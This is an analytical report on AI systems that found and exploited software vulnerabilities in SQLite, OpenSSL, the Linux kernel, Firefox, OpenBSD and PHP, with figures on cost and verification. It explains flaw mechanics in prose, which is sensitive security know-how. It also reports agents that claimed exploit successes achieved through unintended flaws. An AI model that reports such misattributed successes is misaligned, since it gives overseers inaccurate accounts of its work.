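The record classifies the mistake as numeric truncation, in which a program stores a number in a space too small for it and loses the leading binary digits. For example, 70,000 stored in 16 bits becomes 4,464. In SQLite, a query could contain more aggregate terms (calculations such as a sum or a count over many rows) than there were available columns. The SQLite maintainers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the program might then read past the end of an array. An attacker would first need a way to insert SQL commands into an application.

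Google called the flaw critical, but the score it entered in the public record is 7.2, which counts as high. The score is based on a difficult attack by someone who already has some access rights.

According to Google's *A summer of security*, only "threat actors" had known of the flaw, and the company used Big Sleep together with its intelligence on attackers to find it before they could exploit it. This may well be true, but Google is the only source for it. The company told The Hacker News that its intelligence group had identified "artifacts", meaning digital traces, but it did not name the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give any details of how it had stopped them.

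If it is true, somebody else had found the flaw first, so the case doesn't show that Big Sleep could find flaws people had missed. Big Sleep also had a hint from the intelligence, which might have pointed to SQLite in general or almost to the faulty line. Google's post credits the agent with the discovery, while MITRE's record credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The case is decent evidence that the agent was useful in an urgent investigation, but much weaker evidence of what it could do alone.

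### OpenSSL: twelve flaws in one release

OpenSSL's security release of 27 January 2026 fixed 12 vulnerabilities. Researchers at the security company AISLE had reported all 12, and OpenSSL's advisory credits them by name. OpenSSL rated one flaw high in severity, one moderate and ten low.

The advisory doesn't mention AI. AISLE wrote that AI had discovered all 12 flaws and that its research team had validated them. OpenSSL's acceptance of the flaws is good independent evidence that they were real, but it doesn't show how the work was divided between AISLE's system and its staff, and AISLE has a commercial interest in crediting its system.

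The high-rated flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was in code that reads encrypted messages, including some secure email. Such a message contains an initialization vector, a value that the cipher needs to begin decrypting. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. It did this before testing whether the message was genuine, so an attacker would not have needed a valid key. The likely result was a crash, but OpenSSL's developers thought an attacker might be able to run code on the machine. That risk made the flaw far more dangerous than the one Google had found in OpenSSL in 2024.

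The other flaws were a mixture:

| Kind of fault | Number | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Write outside a buffer | 4 | Crash; in the two most serious cases, possibly remote control |
| Use of an invalid or empty memory address | 5 | Crash |
| No memory error | 3 | Data left unsigned or unencrypted, or wasted memory |

One of the four bad writes resembles the SQLite flaw of 2024. A function returned −1 to signal an error, and the calling code added it to a running length without checking. If the length became negative, OpenSSL wrote a single zero just before the start of the buffer.

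A fuzzer that watches for crashes would have missed the three flaws that didn't involve a memory error. With certain signature methods, for instance, OpenSSL's command-line signing tool read and signed only the first 16 megabytes of a file, then reported success. Someone who checked a 20-megabyte file with the same tool would have seen a valid signature even if the last four megabytes had changed. This behaviour was wrong only because it contradicted the documentation.

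Another of the three was in a fast version of an encryption routine. It processed a message in blocks of 16 bytes but didn't move its position markers forward, so the code for the leftover bytes at the end worked on the beginning of the message again. This left up to 15 bytes at the end unencrypted. Most programs call OpenSSL in a way that avoids this path, so the flaw was rated low.

The total slightly overstates the variety, because three of the five bad-address flaws were the same mistake in different functions, where OpenSSL used a value from a file without checking its type. Luigino Camastra of AISLE reported one in December and the other two on a single day in January. This looks like variant analysis, which is searching for other instances of a known flaw, though either a person or the AI system could have done it.

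AISLE says its system had already found three OpenSSL flaws in one week of August 2025, when only four OpenSSL flaws had CVE-2025 numbers. Ten of the January flaws also received 2025 numbers, so the company claimed to have found 13 of the 14 flaws with 2025 numbers. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes this claim with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*.

That share is remarkable for such a well-examined library, but it reflects effort as well as ability. A company that searches a project systematically while few others do will get most of the credit, even if other people could have found the same flaws. Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, independently reported the moderate-rated flaw about a month after AISLE did. The advisory also lists only the reports that OpenSSL accepted, so readers can't tell from it how many candidates AISLE's staff discarded.

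AISLE's researchers wrote or helped write the fixes for five of the 12 OpenSSL flaws. Three of the 12 also affected version 1.0.2, which is so old that only paying customers still receive fixes for it. At least these three flaws were therefore in code that had been in use for years.

### Linux: every file in the kernel

Heelan had given o3 about 12,000 lines of the kernel and told it what kind of flaw to look for. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model the whole kernel without specifying a kind of flaw. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes his method, based on a talk he gave at a security conference.

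Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model read files and run commands. A short script went through the kernel's source files one at a time. For each file, it started a new session, told Claude that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, suggested the file as a place to look, and asked for the most serious vulnerability. Changing the file each time stopped Claude from repeatedly reporting the same flaw. Because the script covered every file, Carlini also didn't have to choose where to look.

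Carlini's main example was in the kernel's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. The server keeps a copy of its latest reply to each client in case the client repeats a request. Layton (2026) explains in *nfsd* that the space for this copy was 112 bytes, a size a developer had calculated from replies to file-open requests. But when the server refuses to lock a file because another owner has locked it, its reply includes that owner's identifier, which can be up to 1,024 bytes long. The server copied the whole reply without checking its length, so it could write up to 944 bytes past the end of the space.

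An attacker could trigger this over the network without logging in. Lynch says the danger is that an attacker could read kernel memory, but the fault Layton documents is a write, which corrupts memory and is usually worse.

Layton's fix checks a reply's length and doesn't keep a copy if it is too long. This does little harm, since the client has already received the reply. Enlarging the space instead would have made every client's record take up more memory to handle a rare case.

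The flaw was at most about 22 and a half years old when it was fixed, slightly less than the advertised 23. The change that created the 112-byte space, which Lynch quotes, dates from September 2003. Its author sized the space correctly for the requests the server handled at the time and noted that locking would follow "soon". Layton suspected that the flaw appeared when a developer added locking. Either way, it was older than the kernel's current change-tracking system, which dates from 2005.

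This history also suggests why people missed it. The size of the buffer and the format of the lock refusal are each fine on their own, so a reader has to know the NFS protocol well enough to see that one reply can be far longer than the rest. Carlini told the conference that he had never found a flaw of this kind before he had language models, and that he now had "a bunch".

By the time of Lynch's post, Carlini had fixed or reported five kernel flaws. Two were in ksmbd, the server that o3 had examined, and one of those was another use-after-free. Heelan and o3 had evidently not found every flaw even in that small part of the kernel.

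Besides these five, Carlini had several hundred crashes that he had not reported because he hadn't had time to check them and didn't want to send the maintainers "potential slop". Some of these crashes probably share a cause, and others may not matter for security, so the backlog does not amount to hundreds of confirmed vulnerabilities. The total of five mostly reflects how many reports Carlini could check carefully, not the limit of what Claude had found.

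### Anthropic's 500 flaws

Anthropic had already reported many more finds. Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (5 February 2026). Some could only crash a program, while others could corrupt its memory. An Anthropic employee or an outside security researcher had validated each one.

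Anthropic gave the model ordinary command-line programs, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them and no scaffold designed for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic focused the search on memory corruption because such flaws are relatively easy to confirm, so the total reflects what was easy to check as well as what the model was good at. A mistake like OpenSSL's 16-megabyte limit would have been outside the main search.

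Outsiders could check very little of the total at first. Two weeks later, a contributor to a security mailing list, in a message archived by Openwall (2026), traced the fixes for three examples that Anthropic had named. The flaws, in OpenSC, cgif and Ghostscript, appeared to have no CVE numbers. All three fixes were in the projects' public code, so the maintainers evidently considered the flaws real enough to fix. But the latest Ghostscript release, from September 2025, did not include the fix, so users who relied on official releases were still running the faulty code after Anthropic had described the flaw publicly.

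Three confirmed examples out of 500 are consistent with Anthropic's claim but are weak evidence that the full total is accurate. The total is also hard to compare with AISLE's because, without CVE numbers, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would have counted three instances of one mistake as one flaw or three.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, was extending its tests to more realistic code when its system flagged three previously unknown vulnerabilities, though finding new flaws was not the main aim. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* lists two in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and a use-after-free in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Irregular reported all three and worked with the maintainers on fixes.

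### Firefox: counts from both sides

The search of Firefox is better evidence than Anthropic's total because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published its own account. The search began as an attempt to build a harder test than CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every CyberGym task. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how their team at Anthropic assembled a new test set from past Firefox flaws.

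Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of these as well. But some of them might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

The team started with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, which is fairly easy to study on its own and handles untrusted code from every website a user visits. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues then confirmed it. The team sent Mozilla a description and a proposed fix that Claude had written. By the time they finished, Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

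At that rate, three people could not check every crash. Mozilla's engineers looked at several more reports that the team had confirmed by hand, then asked the team to send all its findings in bulk, including crashes that might not be security-related. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the team submitted 112 separate reports.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirms that the work led to 22 CVE numbers, 14 of them for flaws Mozilla rated high-severity, and to the discovery of another 90 bugs without security implications. Those figures add up to 112, so apparently every report described a real bug, and about one in five described a vulnerability. Heelan had estimated 50 false reports for each correct one when he searched for new flaws with o3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Heelan counted everything o3 wrote while Anthropic's team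 submitted only reports backed by a crash, but maintainers care about the accuracy of the reports they receive.

Ben Asher and colleagues point out that 14 high-severity flaws is almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla gives this rating to flaws that ordinary browsing could trigger, and usually judges by the type of crash without trying to build an attack. Some of the 14 may therefore be very hard to exploit.

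To test this, Anthropic gave Claude the flaws its team had submitted and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Claude succeeded with two of the flaws after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Claude was therefore far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, a difference that capture-the-flag scores don't show.

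Some of the minor bugs were assertion failures of the kind fuzzers find. But Mozilla wrote that Claude had also identified types of logic error that fuzzing had not uncovered, in a browser that people had fuzzed and reviewed for decades. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and expected a substantial backlog of similar bugs in other widely used software.

### What maintainers received

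Mozilla's engineers had earlier tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on high-risk parts of Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the results showed some promise but included too many false positives to be practical at scale. AI-generated reports from outsiders were often worse. A maintainer might need hours to establish that a reported problem didn't exist, when anyone could have asked a model to find it with almost no effort.

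Claude's reports were easier to deal with because they came with evidence. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they especially valued the minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the fault, and proposed fixes. If a test case reliably crashes the browser, an engineer can confirm the bug within minutes, whether a person or an AI wrote the test. Mozilla could therefore accept unchecked reports in bulk, which would have overwhelmed its engineers without test cases.

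The Linux kernel's maintainers noticed a similar change. daily.dev, a news service for programmers, reports that the kernel's security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, roughly a tenfold increase or more, and that the maintainers had seen AI-generated noise give way to legitimate reports. The shift to legitimate reports suggests that error rates had fallen a good deal, but a general impression of quality is weaker evidence than Mozilla's counts, and some of the reports may not have come from AI systems.

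Correct reports still create work for maintainers because each one needs a fix, a test and a release, whereas they can simply close a false one. Mozilla typically shipped 20 to 30 security fixes for Firefox a month in 2025, and between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026.

### Why the results improved

Better models explain part of the improvement. Carlini repeated his kernel search with Claude Opus 4.1, which is about six months older than Opus 4.6, and with the more recent Sonnet 4.5. Both found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. Lynch gives no exact counts, but this is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison, since the model was apparently the main thing that changed.

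Specialised scaffolds seem to have become less important for finding flaws. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo needed Naptime's purpose-built tools to do well on small test programs. Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Linux kernel with a general programming tool and a script of a few lines. The model still needed tools to read files and run commands, but vulnerability researchers didn't have to design them.

Automatic checking was probably the main reason maintainers found the reports acceptable. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude worked best when it could test its own output with a reliable tool, which they call a task verifier. For a memory flaw, a crash check like Naptime's can be enough. For a proposed fix, the team used one test to check whether the original fault still occurred and another to check whether the rest of the program still worked.

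Mozilla reached much the same view after it built its own system in early 2026, using Opus 4.6 and its existing fuzzing equipment. It considered the system's ability to write and run test cases the key feature, because the system could then discard suspected bugs that it couldn't reproduce. At first, engineers watched each run and adjusted the instructions. Later they ran many copies of the system in parallel, each assigned to one file.

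Mozilla also found that, besides finding bugs, its system had to recognise duplicates, rank the bugs, pass them to the right people and track the repairs. Much of this had to be specific to Firefox. Carlini's script did none of this, which helps to explain why he had several hundred unchecked crashes while Mozilla was fixing a rising number of bugs.

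## April to November 2026: searches of whole codebases

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. In November, OpenAI reported that its system had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Searches on this scale produced far more reports than people could check.

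By November, Anthropic's models had flagged about 38,000 suspected flaws. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them, and only this smaller figure reflects decisions by people outside Anthropic.

### How Mythos Preview searched

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Anthropic wrote that it had not trained the model specifically to find or exploit flaws and that these abilities came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. It did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to get important software fixed before similar models become widely available. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and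 committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The search method was close to the one Nicholas Carlini had used on the Linux kernel with Claude Opus 4.6. It had four steps, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*:

1. The team put a project's source code and a running copy of the program in an isolated environment without internet access.
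2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that read raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. It finished either by reporting that there was no bug or by writing a report with a working demonstration.
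4. Another copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, so that the team could drop valid but trivial ones.

People then checked the most serious reports before anyone sent them to a maintainer.

The ratings save money compared with Carlini's earlier script, which went through every file in the kernel. They also replace some of the judgement Sean Heelan used to select code for o3, though people still chose the projects. The fourth step is the weakest check, since a copy of the same model may repeat the first copy's mistake.

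### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

The oldest flaw the team described was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and email. A computer receiving data over TCP sends back acknowledgements. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported acknowledgements that can list separate ranges of received data, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sending computer keeps a list of the gaps. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the sender deletes any gap that has been filled and, if necessary, adds a new gap at the end of the list.

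OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless. However, the code for the list had a second mistake. It would write to a null address if one acknowledgement removed the only gap and also added a new one. For that to happen, the start of the range had to test as below one number and above a larger one. TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them gives wrong answers when two numbers are very far apart. Because the start was not checked, an acknowledgement could put it far enough from the other numbers to pass both tests.

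Neither mistake did any damage alone, which helps explain why reviewers missed the problem for so long. A fuzzer would also have had trouble finding it, because it would have had to try an extremely unusual number in exactly the right situation. To find the flaw by reading the code, someone would have to doubt a comparison that is correct for all normal traffic. OpenBSD has since fixed the flaw.

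Carlini and colleagues ran their system on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40, each cost around $500.

The OpenBSD success rate isn't comparable with o3's. Heelan gave o3 the same code 100 times, so he could estimate its chance of finding one flaw. Most of the OpenBSD runs started from different files and had little chance of finding the TCP flaw, so one success in a thousand runs would not mean the model had a 0.1% chance of finding it when looking at the relevant code.

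This was the most serious flaw the team found in a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which is mildly reassuring about the system's security. A remote crash is a real problem for a server or a firewall, but it doesn't let an attacker read or change anything.

### FFmpeg and exploits

The team's second main example was a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. In the common H.264 format, a video frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. It marks unused entries with a special number. If a frame had enough slices, one of them would get that same number, and FFmpeg would treat a nonexistent part of the picture as real and write outside a buffer.

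The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when a developer reorganised the code in 2010. FFmpeg is a common target for fuzzing, but ordinary videos have only a few slices, so a fuzzer that alters them slightly would be very unlikely to reach the marker's number. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also revealed other flaws, three of which FFmpeg fixed in version 8.1.

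The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but such languages let programmers switch off the protection for code that deals directly with hardware, and the flaw was in code of this kind. The model could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic did not name the product because, as of April, its developers had not yet fixed the flaw.

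In other cases it could. Opus 4.6 had made several hundred attempts to exploit the Firefox flaws it found, and only two had succeeded. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by the next morning. The large gap Anthropic had described between finding flaws and exploiting them was gone about a month later.

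### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could inspect almost none of this in April. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. For some of them, it published a hash, which is a short code computed from the report. When Anthropic releases the report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash is good evidence of when Anthropic had the report, but not evidence that the flaw it describes is real.

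Soon after the announcement, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched for CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. It found 75, of which 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly credited Project Glasswing. VulnCheck thought the work was promising but had so far had limited visible effect. The count was a fair correction to the publicity, but weak evidence that the flaws didn't exist, because an embargo would have kept most of them out of the public record at that stage.

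Anthropic later set up a public dashboard. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) those for November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
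| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The first row is the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. By November, outside firms had reviewed about one candidate in six. Their high rate of agreement may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking candidates first.

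The flaws "judged real" also include duplicates of flaws that somebody had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for instance, an attacker normally couldn't reach the code. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May.

The model was much better at recognising flaws than at rating their severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. If that rate held, they reasoned, Anthropic had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that by May reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged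 1,587 to be real but only 1,094, or 62% of those examined, to be high or critical.

### Flaws that other people found first

Carlini and colleagues preferred new flaws to benchmarks because they wanted to rule out memorisation. That works if the flaw is new, but several of Anthropic's flaws weren't new by the time it reported them. VulnCheck reviewed the findings that Anthropic had revealed and counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. In one OpenSSL case, the security company AISLE had already found the flaw and supplied a fix.

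Delay probably explains many of these cases. If Anthropic finds a flaw in May and reports it in August, somebody else can find it in between. The model would still have made a genuine discovery, but the maintainers would already know about the flaw. VulnCheck expected the problem to grow as unreported findings got older.

By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this process. Some of the remaining findings are duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported others directly, but it acknowledged that it had not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacked the capacity.

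Several maintainers were also short of time, according to Anthropic's May update, which the link collection skybrian-links quotes, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

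Anthropic's findings now extended beyond memory errors. Its November list includes a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that allowed forged certificates, and one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and become an administrator.

### Reports that nobody had checked

Some maintainers wanted all of the model's findings without waiting for human review. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers reports directly from the model. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and often includes a proposed fix. According to Infobae, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months of scanning by then, and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them.

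That last figure was probably too high. The November dashboard gives 3,225 reports sent directly to maintainers, and Anthropic explained that this total had fallen since October because it had discovered that many reports were duplicates of its own other findings. It had also withdrawn some. (The dashboard's larger number of candidates partly reflects a longer period, which starts in November 2025.)

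Specialists tested an early version of the scanner by examining 97 findings from 48 projects that it had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid.

Maintainers' accounts are more useful here than Anthropic's test. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He found Anthropic's, including the unreviewed ones, "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Like Mozilla's engineers, he especially valued reports with a working demonstration.

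The Russian-language article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) includes two more accounts. Daniel Stenberg, who created the file-transfer program curl, said the scanner helped find one of curl's most serious vulnerabilities in recent years. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL counted 74 reports, of which two were false and five led to CVE numbers, which identify officially recorded vulnerabilities. Many of the other correct reports presumably described ordinary bugs or minor weaknesses.

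These three maintainers look after well-known security-related projects and are used to handling reports. Anthropic says the scanner is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so a project with one overworked volunteer might have a much worse experience. The terms of use warn that a report may misjudge a flaw's severity and that a proposed fix may break the program.

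### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI instead tried to automate most of the checking. In mid-October 2026, its Cyber team ran an unreleased model on the latest Linux kernel. OpenAI published the results on 4 November, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes them in detail. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled on 5 November.

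The search was mainly for local privilege escalation flaws, which let a user with limited rights gain full control of a machine (root access). An attacker must already have an account on the machine, or some other way of running a program there, to use such a flaw.

A first group of AI agents selected the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports 5,034 separate targets in this selection. Other agents then searched the selected code, tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and wrote exploits for the most promising ones.

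| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | About 2.8 million lines |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents took 12 hours to find the 2,308 suspects and 30 hours to reproduce three-quarters of them. They also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws and produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information from the kernel. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

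Reports disagree about how many of the 584 suspected flaws that the agents couldn't reproduce were mistakes. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls them all false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only about 3% of them came from errors in the model's analysis. A real flaw can be hard to reproduce if it depends on timing or unusual hardware, so Punto Informatico probably overstates the number of mistakes.

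The last step in the table removes repeats. The 1,169 exploits came from 948 flaws, because some flaws had more than one exploit. The 1,724 reproduced findings may contain similar repeats, so 948 is the safer number to quote.

### When an exploit succeeds for the wrong reason

In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them did give root access, but through a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was meant to test.

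These 20 exploits worked, so a test that checked only for root access would have passed them all, and the count of flaws would have been wrong. If 20 agents had all used the same easy flaw, OpenAI could have recorded 20 serious vulnerabilities when there was one. The maintainers might also have rushed to fix minor bugs while the dangerous flaw stayed open.

OpenAI responded by tightening the agents' instructions and adding a separate check that each exploit used the intended flaw. The October figures come from after this change, so they are more believable than earlier figures would have been. But OpenAI designed the check and carried out the human review itself. Maintainers had accepted far fewer than 948 flaws when OpenAI published its results.

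### What the searches cost

OpenAI had run earlier searches of the same kind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 privilege escalation exploits in June. ENTER.CO reports the result of a larger run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested its system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a reward programme in which researchers use real flaws, not planted ones, to attack a hardened Linux kernel with fewer features exposed.

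| Run | Privilege escalation exploits | Cost in API credits | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |
| kernelCTF test | 21 | $32,936 | $1,568 |

The October run found almost six times as many flaws as the July run and cost about 59% less per flaw. Some of this improvement probably came from the model and some from better instructions and checks, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. The runs are comparable only if they covered similar parts of the kernel. The October total could also include unfixed flaws that the July run had already found.

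All these costs exclude the time of the staff who built the system and reviewed its results. API credits reflect what OpenAI charges customers, and its own costs may be quite different.

OpenAI estimated that the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, because one hacking contest has paid $20,000 for an exploit of this kind and another has paid $70,000. The estimate isn't very meaningful, because contests pay these prices for exploits that are rare, and no organiser would pay the same for the 900th.

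The kernelCTF test is a better comparison, since Google had set up the target to be difficult and other people were attacking it too. OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours, while Google had accepted 26 previously unknown privilege escalation exploits from all participants in 2026. But Google confirms the exploits it accepts, whereas the 21 were OpenAI's own count, and OpenAI wrote only of what they would earn if Google accepted them. Some of the 21 might also have used the same flaws as the 26.

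There is also some evidence that the model did more than repeat what it had read. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers identified ten techniques they had never seen. They showed these to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who hadn't seen them either. OpenAI did not publish the techniques, for safety reasons.

### Whether the Linux flaws were unknown

The scan and the manual analysis took ten days. By the end, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux and had patches for another 43 in staging. People were reporting or discussing another 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, they total 403 flaws, or 43% of those OpenAI counted.

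Help Net Security takes these figures as a sign that the maintainers were working fast, while TechRadar takes them to mean that some of the flaws weren't new. Both are probably partly right. OpenAI thanked the maintainers for urgently fixing the problems. It also thanked the wider security community for contributing its own findings, so some of the 403 flaws had evidently been found without OpenAI's help.

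Those flaws count as previously unknown only if an agent found them before another researcher reported them. For example, a flaw reported on the fifth day of the run would still qualify if an agent had found it on the first. The number of previously unknown flaws could therefore be anywhere from about 545 to 948. Even 545 isn't a firm minimum, because people also report kernel flaws privately.

This uncertainty doesn't matter much for judging the model's ability, because an agent that finds a flaw without having seen somebody else's report has done the same work whether or not it was first. The overlap also supports the results, because other people had independently concluded that many of the flaws were real. It would count against the model only if the agents had been able to read the public discussions, or if the model had learned of the flaws in training.

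The overlap is more worrying for security, because if several groups can find the same flaw within days, an attacker can too, and an embargo on disclosing it gives less protection. Many people were searching the kernel in 2026. Anthropic's November list includes two Linux use-after-free flaws that allowed privilege escalation. Developers outside the largest AI companies found another serious flaw, Copy Fail, with help from their tool Xint Code, after a language model had searched the kernel for about an hour, according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*.

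OpenAI advised anyone running Linux to treat an ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches as equivalent to root access for an attacker with enough resources. Since an attacker needs only one flaw, the advice is reasonable even if the true number of new flaws is closer to 545.

OpenAI sends its reports and patches to maintainers through an initiative called Patch the Planet. In earlier work for the initiative, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing set-up with dozens of entry points in less than a day. According to OpenAI, the engineers estimated that this would usually take several weeks by hand. In 2024, models wrote one fuzz target at a time for Google's generator. Now a model could also choose what to test and discard weak results, while people set the goals.

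### PHP and Firefox

On 21 October, government officials in several countries, including the United States and Japan, warned companies about two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable web server without a password. Officials told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites offline. Some services at Wikipedia and 4chan went offline until their operators patched them.

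The flaws had existed for decades. Researchers at the security company Wiz considered them among the most severe ever found in PHP, and arguably in any software. They said demonstrating an attack had required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

It is less clear how much the model contributed to the discovery. The headline of Sabin (2026), *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, gives AI more credit than the article, which reports that researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model. OpenAI claimed that its model helped find one of the two. The warnings and shutdowns are strong independent evidence that the flaws were dangerous, but they do not show what the model did. It may have found the original mistake, worked out how to exploit it, or helped with something smaller.

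OpenAI credited GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox and helping to write the patches. ITPro reports that Mozilla has fixed them. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had found 14 flaws of that severity in two weeks. The higher number is impressive because Mozilla had already been using AI to search Firefox for months, so it had probably fixed many of the easier flaws. But one can't say how much better GPT-6 Cyber was than Opus 4.6 without knowing how long it searched or what the search cost.

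Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. But as with the flaws Opus 4.6 found, a high rating doesn't mean an attacker could easily exploit them.

### Reports and fixes

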